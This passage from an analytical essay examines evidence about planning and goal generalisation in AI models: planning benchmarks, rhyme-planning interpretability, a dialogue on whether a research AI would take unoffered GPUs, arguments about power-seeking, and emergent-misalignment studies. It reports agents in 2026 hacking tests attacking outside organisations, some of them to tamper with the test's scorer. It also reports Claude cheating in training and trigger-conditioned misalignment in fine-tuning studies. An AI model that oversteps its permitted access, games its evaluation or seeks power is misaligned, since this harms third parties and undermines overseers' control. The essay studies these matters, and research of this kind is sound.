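|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, on the ordinary tasks. When the tasks were disguised with meaningless names, Gemini solved 14 fewer of them and wrote far more reasoning.

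Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini's reasoning, which Google lets users read, that the model regularly recognised disguised versions of Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone. For example, it noticed that a puzzle about nameless things on a grid was about pushing boxes, and it could then have drawn on whatever it had learned about Sokoban. But it never recognised the other four domains. The disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. Recognising the puzzles therefore doesn't explain how the model could still solve them in disguise.

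This is strong evidence that the best models can plan without familiar words. It is weaker evidence that they can plan in unfamiliar environments, because only the names and the particular tasks were new. The rules of all eight domains came from a public competition, and texts about them were available to anyone collecting training data.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, also uses new rules. It consists of small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and a way to select a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess its aim and then plan towards it. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in the earlier ones.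 The designers tested every game on ten members of the public and considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished it.

The designers also had a practical test of novelty. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is the kind of measure needed to address Yudkowsky and Ngo's disagreement, because the designers could apply it before any model played. But it compares the games only with each other, not with whatever a developer later trains a model on.

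A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and a model needs 100, its score for the level is the square of 10/100, or 1%. A total score of 30% therefore doesn't mean a model won 30% of the games.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, at 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its results in April. Two newer models scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, a record at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's system for managing the model's memory.

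ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under the second set of conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra therefore probably did not win by trying everything. It seems to have formed a model of each game after about as much experience as a person needs, or less.

The games test whether a model can plan and discover what the goal is, but they don't show that it has goals of its own. The instructions begin by telling the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Astra had to work out what winning meant, but the instructions had already given it a reason to try.

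### Where the planning happens

Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves as the record grew. The model could see its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to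 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The extra points probably come from letting the model keep the rules it learns while playing. They don't come from a planner inside the harness, since neither setting contains any knowledge about the games. A model can't have the rules of a truly new game in its weights, so it has to learn them during play and keep them somewhere. If the harness discards them, the model still has its general method of planning but no rules to plan with. The Sokoban network had a similar problem when researchers erased its memory of earlier steps.

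More reasoning didn't make up for the missing memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the memory-keeping harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. If the "none" setting does switch off most of the reasoning, the memory-keeping harness had little hidden reasoning to keep, and a good record of the game may have mattered more. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because OpenAI doesn't reveal what the setting changes inside the model.

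Other harnesses give the model more help. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that has the model write its understanding of a game as a program it can run, and use each batch of moves to test a prediction. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games. In one game, the agent checked its program against twenty recorded frames while carrying out a 42-move plan, and went on to finish all six levels. Some of this planning happens in ordinary code outside the network. The model wrote that code, but people decided that the model should predict and test, so they deserve part of the credit.

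It is also unclear how far human help of this kind generalises. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to develop harnesses on three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that he accepts general settings available to every customer but not harnesses made for the benchmark. This distinction is sensible when testing whether planning carries over, because a harness made for the benchmark can do planning that general settings leave to the model.

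### Choosing the rhyme first

Scores can't show how a model reaches its moves. Some researchers have looked for plans inside language models by studying rhymes, because a poet who hasn't thought ahead to the end of a line may find no rhyming word that fits.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the next line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". So the model had chosen an ending in advance and written the line to lead up to it.

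Later work suggests this isn't universal. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave nearly the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the representations of "habit" had no effect until the last word, so it had improvised the rhyme. The model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In a program that sorts pairs by their second element, it was preparing a "1" eight tokens ahead, and when the researchers suppressed this, it closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. It switched between planning and improvising even within a single task.

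*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning for rhymes in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. But *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that the answer depends heavily on what counts as a plan. Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines then took the other rhyme. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models instead used the last word of the first line when they reached the point where a rhyme was needed.

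*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning. A plan must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later and also shape the words that lead up to it. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" instead of "a", a model must already represent "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made it do worse. In couplets, however, even this model rarely planned backwards from the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen steered it towards a new rhyme, it often produced one, but the words before the rhyme didn't prepare for it any better than the original words had.

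Hanna and Ameisen found no single mechanism that served all these tasks. The circuits had a common outline, in which a representation of the planned word activates others that prepare for it, but planning for "an" and for a rhyme used different mechanisms. They describe planning as a set of piecemeal abilities, which a model learns sooner for tasks that are common and important in its training. Of the five tests set out earlier, the one about a shared mechanism therefore slightly favours Ngo so far, at least in small models.

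Their explanation for the piecemeal pattern also matters for larger models. Planning backwards is hard to learn, so a model may first use up every easier way of reducing its errors, as the robot on the grid kept its short rule until too many maps had dead ends. Ordinary pretraining may further weaken the pressure to plan, because after each guess the model sees the word the human author wrote and never has to continue from its own bad choice. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from whatever it has written, even if that makes a good ending hard to reach. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan, but their experiments didn't compare the two kinds of training.

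The rhyme studies provide little evidence about planning in new environments, since models have read many couplets. They also look for plans that a model never writes down. Astra can plan in its notes, and a network that can write out each step and read it back needs to do much less planning internally.

### Is it recombined material?

Much of the best evidence for a modern version of Yudkowsky's old description of GPT-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which built ARC-AGI-3. The foundation thinks developers made the earlier ARC puzzles easy for models by training them on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of such puzzles, then train it on the reasoning that led to checked answers. A new puzzle will then resemble many the model has already solved. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on a puzzle written in numbers, the model translated the numbers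 into the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* argues more generally that models remain tied to the kinds of reasoning their training covered, and that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way.

The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public and could have trained it on similar ones, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5 clearly beat one model on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with it and another model on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. OpenAI had even longer to prepare Astra. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, Ngo could call the new games strongly similar to its training, and we would learn less from its success about Yudkowsky's weak similarities.

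The contrast with humans is too sharp, though. Burke and Wills could reason well, but they died because they lacked the Yandruwandha's knowledge of nardoo. People also build new plans mostly from ideas they already have, as NASA's engineers did with Newton's laws, and we still call that planning.

The best reply to the sceptic is that a model still has to combine what it has learned to suit a situation it hasn't memorised. ARC Prize found that in one game, Astra had invented a shorthand for the lengths of some coloured mechanisms and used it to write down which to extend or shorten, and in what order. Astra had learned what those mechanisms did only by playing. It may have learned how to investigate a game and plan a route through it from millions of examples, but this method is just what Yudkowsky says can carry over. Similarly, in the four disguised domains that it never recognised, Gemini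 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly as often as it did without the disguise.

Recombination and planning are compatible, so a better question for a sceptic is how widely the learned method applies. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules, responds the same way each time and ends when the player wins. ARC Prize accepts that this is much tidier than the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. A model that learned its method on tidy puzzles might still fail in a negotiation, where the other side adapts to what the model does and there may be no clear sign that the task is finished.

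## Can an AI plan well in some contexts and not in others?

Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott spent much of their written dialogue on one test case. In it, an AI can carry out a six-month machine learning research project by roughly the methods a person would use. The project requires it to choose an objective, divide the work into steps, test its ideas and revise its plans. The AI runs short of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and there are more on a server that nobody has offered it. The question is whether it would try to get them.

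Gillen and MacDermott agreed that the project itself takes planning. But MacDermott thought the AI might be a machine for executing research projects, which uses the GPUs it has and has no reason to take more, even if it could. He called this a context-dependent goal. The goal explains how the AI chooses between experiments, but not why it runs experiments instead of breaking into the server.

Gillen at first thought MacDermott meant an AI that pursues an outcome but has a rule against certain strategies. He accepted that such an AI could exist and remain stable, but thought that giving it the right rules would be about as hard as giving it the right goal. MacDermott actually meant that if an AI learned research by imitating people, and nobody in its training data took over a server, the idea might not occur to it.

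The same difference exists in people. Suppose a cook runs out of butter during a dinner service and thinks of using oil or changing the menu. Her neighbour has butter and never locks his back door. She may have considered taking the butter and ruled it out, or she may never have thought of it. An onlooker can't tell which, but she would behave differently in the two cases if somebody mentioned the door.

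### From memorised plans to planning on the spot

Gillen described a range of programs, from those that repeat a fixed series of actions to those that choose every action by working backwards from a target outcome. Programs in between memorise more abstract patterns, so they can handle new situations that resemble their training only abstractly. He suggested that MacDermott's AI was somewhat towards the memorising end, which would make it general enough for research but not for getting hold of GPUs.

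MacDermott accepted this description but added that an AI could be at different points on the range in different contexts. It might look many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it had heard, without considering their effect. He also thought that breadth of knowledge and breadth of planning were separate. A locksmith knows how to open every door in his street but doesn't use this knowledge to plan his evenings.

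Gillen thought the two were separate in less capable systems but would stop being separate as ability became more general. Researchers constantly notice that they lack knowledge they need, find a way to get it and use it in their plans. An AI that can do research must have practised this habit on thousands of different problems. It would be strange if it could search papers and run experiments to find what it needed, but couldn't search its own memory for a useful fact about servers. Gillen granted that the habit might fail for some odd set of goals or contexts. But an AI that had the habit in only a few contexts couldn't discover things nobody knew, and they had assumed that this AI could.

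He then claimed that in any truly novel six-month project he could find more than ten parts that were further from the AI's training than the route to the GPUs was. He argued that an AI that can manage those parts should also be able to manage the route. He admitted that his idea of distance was intuitive, and that what matters is which situations the learner treats as alike. MacDermott said he had no refutation and needed to think about it.

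The comparison is more convincing about whether an AI has an ability than about whether it will use it. MacDermott said that he would rather discuss the AI's propensity to take the GPUs than its capability, and Gillen replied that he had meant propensity. But we can't infer that a chemist shoplifts from the fact that she invented a new reaction, even though inventing it was much further from her schooling than shoplifting would be. Gillen later argued that nothing distinguishes looking for GPUs from ordinary research, but there is a difference if the GPUs belong to somebody else. A language model can learn this difference because people write a great deal about what belongs to whom, and developers can reward the model for acting on it.

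*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* gives a longer argument for Gillen's side. It considers tasks on the scale of curing cancer, which people have to describe by their outcome because nobody can list the steps in advance. Such tasks involve too many and varied obstacles for an AI to have memorised a response to each, so it has to work out strategies as obstacles arise. Its behaviour will therefore be approximately consequentialist.

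The report defines a purely consequentialist goal by a condition that we can write like this:

P(G | S, A) = P(G | S)

G means that the AI achieves its goal, S is how the world ends up, and A is what the AI did on the way. The condition is that once we know S, A gives us no further information about whether the AI achieved its goal. It holds if the goal is just a finished project, because a project completed on stolen GPUs then counts as much as one completed on borrowed ones. It fails if the goal is to finish the project with the GPUs available, because whether the same result counts as success can then depend on which GPUs the AI used.

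The argument about obstacles shows that the AI must be able to find actions that lead to a given outcome, but not that the AI's own goals satisfy the condition. The report itself lists some human motives that don't satisfy it, such as disgust, fear of heights and a prohibition on killing, and people with these motives have done a lot of novel science.

### Capability as stored computation

MacDermott traced part of his disagreement with Gillen to their different starting points. Gillen began with an ideal planner and imagined an imperfect version of it, so he saw a more capable AI as one that searched more and memorised less. MacDermott began with existing AI systems and imagined them improving. In his experience, systems mostly improve by storing more useful computation, in the form of better judgements, behaviours and habits of thought. These might combine into behaviour that looks consequentialist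 without the AI doing more searching.

He gave the example of two chess programs that search in the same way. One uses a few rules written by a programmer to judge the positions it reaches, and the other uses very good estimates that it learned. The second plays far better and pursues victory more consistently. But if each examines a thousand positions before it moves, the second plans no more than the first.

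Gillen agreed that storing plans and knowledge is very useful. He thought it was least useful when an obstacle was new, because the AI has no stored answer to it and may not notice which old answers no longer apply. Language models at the time often failed on simplified versions of well-known riddles. For example, a model asked how a farmer can row a goat across a river, with no wolf or cabbage, might still send him back and forth. Gillen thought that long reasoning might let models cope with new obstacles, but this reasoning would then be a second algorithm running on top of the language model, and it would generalise in its own way.

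MacDermott asked whether a language model would need more consequentialist algorithms to become a competent consequentialist, or could just run the same sort of algorithms better. Gillen thought the question hardly arose, because he counted any algorithm, whatever it was made of, as consequentialist if it kept reaching its outcome despite a wide range of new obstacles. He added that an observer would have to know the AI's history to be sure it wasn't repeating something it had done before.

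Gillen's definition is compatible with MacDermott's main point. An AI that relies on stored judgements can overcome new obstacles where those judgements are good and fail where they are bad, as KataGo failed around rings of stones. So an AI could plan well in some contexts and badly in others even if it used the same general search procedure in all of them.

### Knowledge that only works one way

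Gillen argued that with enough varied data, almost any learner would acquire the general habits of research. MacDermott thought this depended a great deal on how the learner stored its knowledge. An AI that kept everything it knew in one long list and had unlimited time could easily learn to search the whole list for anything relevant. Real language models have shown a limitation called the reversal curse. A model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not be able to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

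A model with the reversal curse would plan better in some contexts than in others. MacDermott pointed out that it could much more easily trick Tom Cruise into thinking it knew his mother than trick her into thinking it knew her son. He asked whether Gillen believed that training the model as an agent would remove the curse.

Some knowledge is harder to reach than other knowledge, just as people who know the alphabet can't quickly say it backwards. But Gillen expected the procedure for searching for knowledge to be available everywhere. An AI that can't remember something might think of a hundred related things, or consider where it could find the answer, and neither method depends on the subject.

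This seems the right way to divide the question, because a general method can give uneven results. But the unevenness matters less if the AI can look things up. A model that can't recall the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could find it with one search, so the reversal curse would delay its plan by a few seconds.

### "Blah"

MacDermott also tried to show that arbitrary training could shape what an AI does without changing its goal. In his simplest example, developers train a model to print only "blah" whenever the prompt contains that word, and otherwise train it as a capable agent. He was more than 80% confident that the model would usually learn a simple rule for these prompts rather than search for strategies for printing "blah".

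Gillen wasn't sure. The model might print the word because it found it beautiful, expected punishment if it didn't, or had something like a compulsion. The same weights produce every token, which gives some reason to expect the same algorithm everywhere. Gillen also offered a counterexample, an eleven-character string that language models have seen a huge number of times, nearly always with the same last letter. He suggested that if models picked up simple rules so easily, they shouldn't be able to write the string with a different ending when asked.

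MacDermott answered that this string never conflicts with a model's usual ways of predicting text. In the "blah" training, by contrast, the right answer is "blah" even when everything in the prompt suggests that the next word is "dog". Only the "blah" training therefore pushes the model to bypass its usual methods. Gillen said that MacDermott had persuaded him about single words, but he still doubted that the same would hold for longer behaviour.

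In the next example, developers forbid a model to use the letter "g" in its reasoning. MacDermott thought the model would find synonyms, but might also drift away from techniques with names like "graph aggregation". Gillen accepted that some drift was likely on problems with many solutions. If a problem had only one solution, he expected the model to find it however often the letter came up, because a model that missed such solutions would score badly in training. This suggests that an arbitrary habit is most likely to survive where it does little harm to the model's performance.

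After MacDermott's third example, about research style, Gillen agreed that many things besides goals affect which strategies an agent uses, and that training can instil them. When they published the unfinished dialogue, they still disagreed about what happens in new situations. MacDermott expected these influences to persist, while Gillen expected planning to override many of them.

The chess network's cautious habit overrode its winning move, which slightly supports MacDermott's view. Gillen could say that the network had not yet had the chance to unlearn the habit in training.

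The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers could use influences like these. An AI that optimised the far future would need almost exactly the right values, whereas an AI that follows instructions mainly needs to reject certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown. Its reasons could be strange, as long as it rejects these actions whenever it could take them. He concedes that an AI which also has long-term aims might look for a strategy close to the rejected one that its scruples don't rule out.

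### Does the habit of seeking power carry over?

GPUs are one form of power, and people have made an argument like Gillen's about power in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, describes it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Developers train a model to pursue many goals in many environments, and gaining power is one of the strategies that help with nearly all of them. According to this argument, the model will therefore "generalize the lesson", either by coming to seek power for its own sake or by reasoning about each new task in a way that leads it to seek power as a means.

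Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says the argument assumes that a model has a single narrow goal and pursues it in a clean, consequentialist way. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit many humanlike motives, or personas, from the text they learn to predict. Later training mostly selects among these personas. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out its means from the goal alone.

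A reader in the essay's online discussion quoted Yudkowsky's reply to the first part of this. Yudkowsky says that the number of goals makes no difference, and that an extremely capable AI that wanted both paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. That seems right if all the AI's goals concern outcomes and it will use any means to achieve them. But it doesn't address Amodei's point that training can also teach the means.

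Amodei also gives an example of what can carry over between contexts. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved this by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help the researchers understand the environments. A model could learn that cheating works under either instruction, so that lesson alone doesn't explain the destructive behaviour, which seems to have depended on what the cheating implied about Claude's character.

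Amodei expects models to develop many strange behaviours, some of them coherent and persistent and some destructive. A model might even seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

One commenter defended a position like his by contrasting consequentialist reasoning with what they called "shaped cognition". A consequentialist programming agent looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and may notice that taking over the world is one of them. An agent with shaped cognition has learned to do the sorts of things that produce good code. It might find no fault in the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, just as a person can agree that a plan is logical and do something else. The commenter thought that language models mostly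 work this way, but admitted that the argument was too weak to justify the risk of building a very powerful AI.

The commenter's opponent replied that it hardly matters what any particular AI is like, because consequentialism is so effective that if one developer builds a powerful AI without it, another can build a more powerful one with it. He thought the best way to see this was to study fierce competition, with large rewards for success and no limits on methods. This argument is about which systems will eventually win, and the opponent allowed that current training might not produce consequentialists for a while. The argument gives no reason to think that the research AI in Gillen's test case would take the GPUs.

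### Imitation and what might replace it

Steven Byrnes agrees with Amodei that present language models aren't ruthless, but he doesn't expect this to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he asks how an AI could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences, which choosing actions at random would never achieve. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about, or it predicts what a skilled person would do and does that.

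Byrnes believes that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and that they are fairly mild because the people they imitate are. He thinks a search for whatever achieves an objective turns even harmless objectives into ruthless ones. "It's bad to lie", for example, becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He expects that language models will either keep relying on imitation, never get far beyond what people know, and be overtaken by a different kind of AI, or get further because someone makes them consequentialists. In both cases he expects ruthless AI unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

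In the comments, Byrnes asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry without any outside teacher, and he asks whether the models could do something comparable. They would have to keep some new ideas and discard others, and Byrnes thinks their errors would pile up unless something selected the ideas by their results. Over the centuries, that selection would increasingly shape the models, reducing the influence of the human text they started from.

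Several readers objected. One noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the training of language models. Byrnes grants in a footnote that his claim about imitation isn't obvious, and it is harder to defend now that models plan much better following the use of reinforcement learning. Another reader suggested that developers could keep training a model's character as long as it kept learning, so that it interpreted new experiences through its existing values, as people do. Byrnes replied that this kind of learning needs some standard of success, and that maximising it would eventually crowd out the model's niceness.

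Humans are a difficult case for his argument, since they plan well enough to build a civilisation but mostly aren't ruthless. He attributes their general lack of ruthlessness to social instincts, which humans evolved and nobody yet knows how to give an AI.

He also overlooks a difference between how an AI learns and how it then chooses. Reinforcement learning selects behaviour by its results, but it may leave the AI with a habit, like the one that kept Adams's rats pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. An AI trained on results might learn to do good research and end up with the stored computation MacDermott described. Training on results can therefore make an AI more effective without making it search for every possible means. We can learn how often this happens only by studying the models.

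### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test when some began a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 joined in. These figures come from Greenblatt's summary of an investigation for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The full report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

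The investigators also read the agents' reasoning and found that they most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. This closely resembles the habit Gillen described, because the agents lacked knowledge that would help with their task and sought it by a route nobody had offered them.

Later that month, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs. According to its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and did no harm that the institute knows of. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

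Both incidents are evidence against the idea that an AI given a task will use only the means its developers had in mind. They are much weaker evidence about whether planning spreads from one domain to another. In Gillen's test case, a research AI would have to start hacking. These agents were already hacking because that was their task, and only the target was new, which is a smaller change than moving to a new domain.

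The test conditions made it easier still, because AISI had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards and given them internet access. Out-Law reports that AISI also listed the lack of explicit prohibitions as a possible cause. The versions it tested weren't on sale, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes its advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

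The OpenAI agents may have been in a situation even closer to their training. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been communicating through unauthorised channels during training since May. If those runs were rewarded, some of what the agents did in July may have been a strategy they had already learned. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. Without that information, nobody can say how much of the July attack the agents worked out on the spot.

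The incidents also don't show a single goal that carries over between contexts. The agents' most common goal was to do well on the test they were taking, and the same model might have no goal involving Hugging Face when a user asks it to plan a holiday.

The 700 agents also can't be counted as 700 separate pieces of evidence, because most of the activity came from copies of one model that were sharing their discoveries. Once a few had started, the others encountered an attack that was already under way. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

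AISI's runs are more useful for estimating how often this happens, because 112 of them involved no unsanctioned actions. The runs covered seven models, according to Information Security Buzz, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AlgeriaTech reports that 43 of the runs used Mythos 5. If that is right, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in eight or nine of its runs, or about a fifth, and the other six models together did so in one or two of 79.

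A run can be uneventful for several reasons, so the uneventful runs don't prove that the models usually respect limits. The agent may have solved the problem without needing outside help, got stuck before outside help would have been useful, never thought of it, or thought of it and decided against it. Only the last two resemble the context-dependent goal that MacDermott had in mind, and only the last involves anything like a scruple.

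If acting against outsiders looked useful at some point in all 43 of Mythos 5's runs, it held back about four times in five. If acting looked useful in only ten runs, it went ahead eight or nine times out of ten. The published counts fit both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to check the runs without such action and count how many times each agent had the opportunity.

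## Can a small internal change alter a language model's conduct in every context?

MacDermott expected training on the word "blah" to affect only prompts that contained it. The effects of other kinds of narrow training spread much further. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention.

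Betley and colleagues then asked the model other questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers to eight hand-picked questions were malicious or dangerous, as were about 6% of its answers to a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way. Emergent misalignment is the name for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct.

Betley and colleagues trained a model on code without the flaws, and it behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same flawed code with requests saying that the user needed it for a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore don't explain the effect, which seems to depend on what the answers imply about whoever gives them.

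Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it by training models on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked a model trained on wrong advice about cars for ten quick ways to make money, and its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

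### How small the cause can be

Yudkowsky claims that something small can govern the behaviour of something large. Here researchers can make the small thing themselves and count its parts.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, did this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the model's own weights alone. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes the output of one weight matrix W like this:

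output = Wx + s(a · x)b

Here *x* is the list of numbers entering the matrix, *a* and *b* are lists that training adjusts, and *s* is a fixed scale. The product a · x is a single number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of the same list, *b*, whatever the input.

Turner and colleagues put one such adapter in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with about 14.7 billion parameters. The adapter caused emergent misalignment with only 18,944 numbers (13,824 in *a* and 5,120 in *b*), about one for every 780,000 parameters in the model.

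In a companion paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the model's average internal activity when it gave misaligned answers with its activity when it gave good ones. The difference is a direction, a pattern that researchers can add to or remove from the activity. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, while removing it suppressed most of the misalignment, even in models trained on other bad data with larger adapters.

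Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o by another method. They used a second network to break the model's activity into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that had become more active after the bad training. The feature with the most influence on misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour of the retrained models.

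Each set of bad data led to its own mixture of misconduct, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. For example, strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

### Every context?

The misconduct spreads widely but unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored answers for harmlessness and found that a model's average score could range from 73 on one question to 99 on another. They could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions from the model's internal activity when it read them before the bad training. The way a model already represents a question therefore partly determines how much the training changes its answer.

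Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a single rank-1 adapter and risky financial advice. Their model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its results changed little on a standard test of whether it would comply with harmful requests. A model that had become worse in every respect should have done badly on both.

Developers can also make the change conditional. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present, but hardly ever without it. This looks like one of MacDermott's context-dependent influences, since the misconduct extends from programming to subjects such as politics but depends on the trigger.

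The measurements are also somewhat fragile. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the protection vanished when the researchers made the lengths similar. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect is probably real, since many teams have seen it in many models, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

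### Why not just learn the narrow lesson?

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave well otherwise. This would fit its training data as well as general misconduct does. Soligo, Turner and colleagues wanted to know why models don't learn this narrow behaviour, so they first had to make a model that did.

They added a penalty to the training:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × change in behaviour elsewhere

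The second term measures how much the model's answers on other subjects differ from the original model's, and λ sets the term's weight. When λ was large enough, the model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects, so a model can represent the narrow solution.

The researchers then compared the two solutions without the penalty. The general solution was more efficient, because it fitted the medical data better for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable. Small random disturbances worsened its fit less, and when training continued without the penalty, a model that started from the narrow solution moved towards the general one.

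Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training to see whether any run would reach a narrow solution without a penalty. No run produced a model that fitted the bad data as well as the others but behaved much better on other subjects.

These results show what counts as simple when a developer trains a finished model. The narrow lesson is the general one plus an exception for everything outside medicine, and exceptions add complexity, as they did for the robot on the grid. But this is only part of the explanation, because "be malicious" would take a very long program if written from scratch. A small change is enough in a language model because the model has already been trained on text about many malicious people. Similarly, a director can tell an experienced actor to play a villain in a few words, although the actor took years to learn how villains behave.

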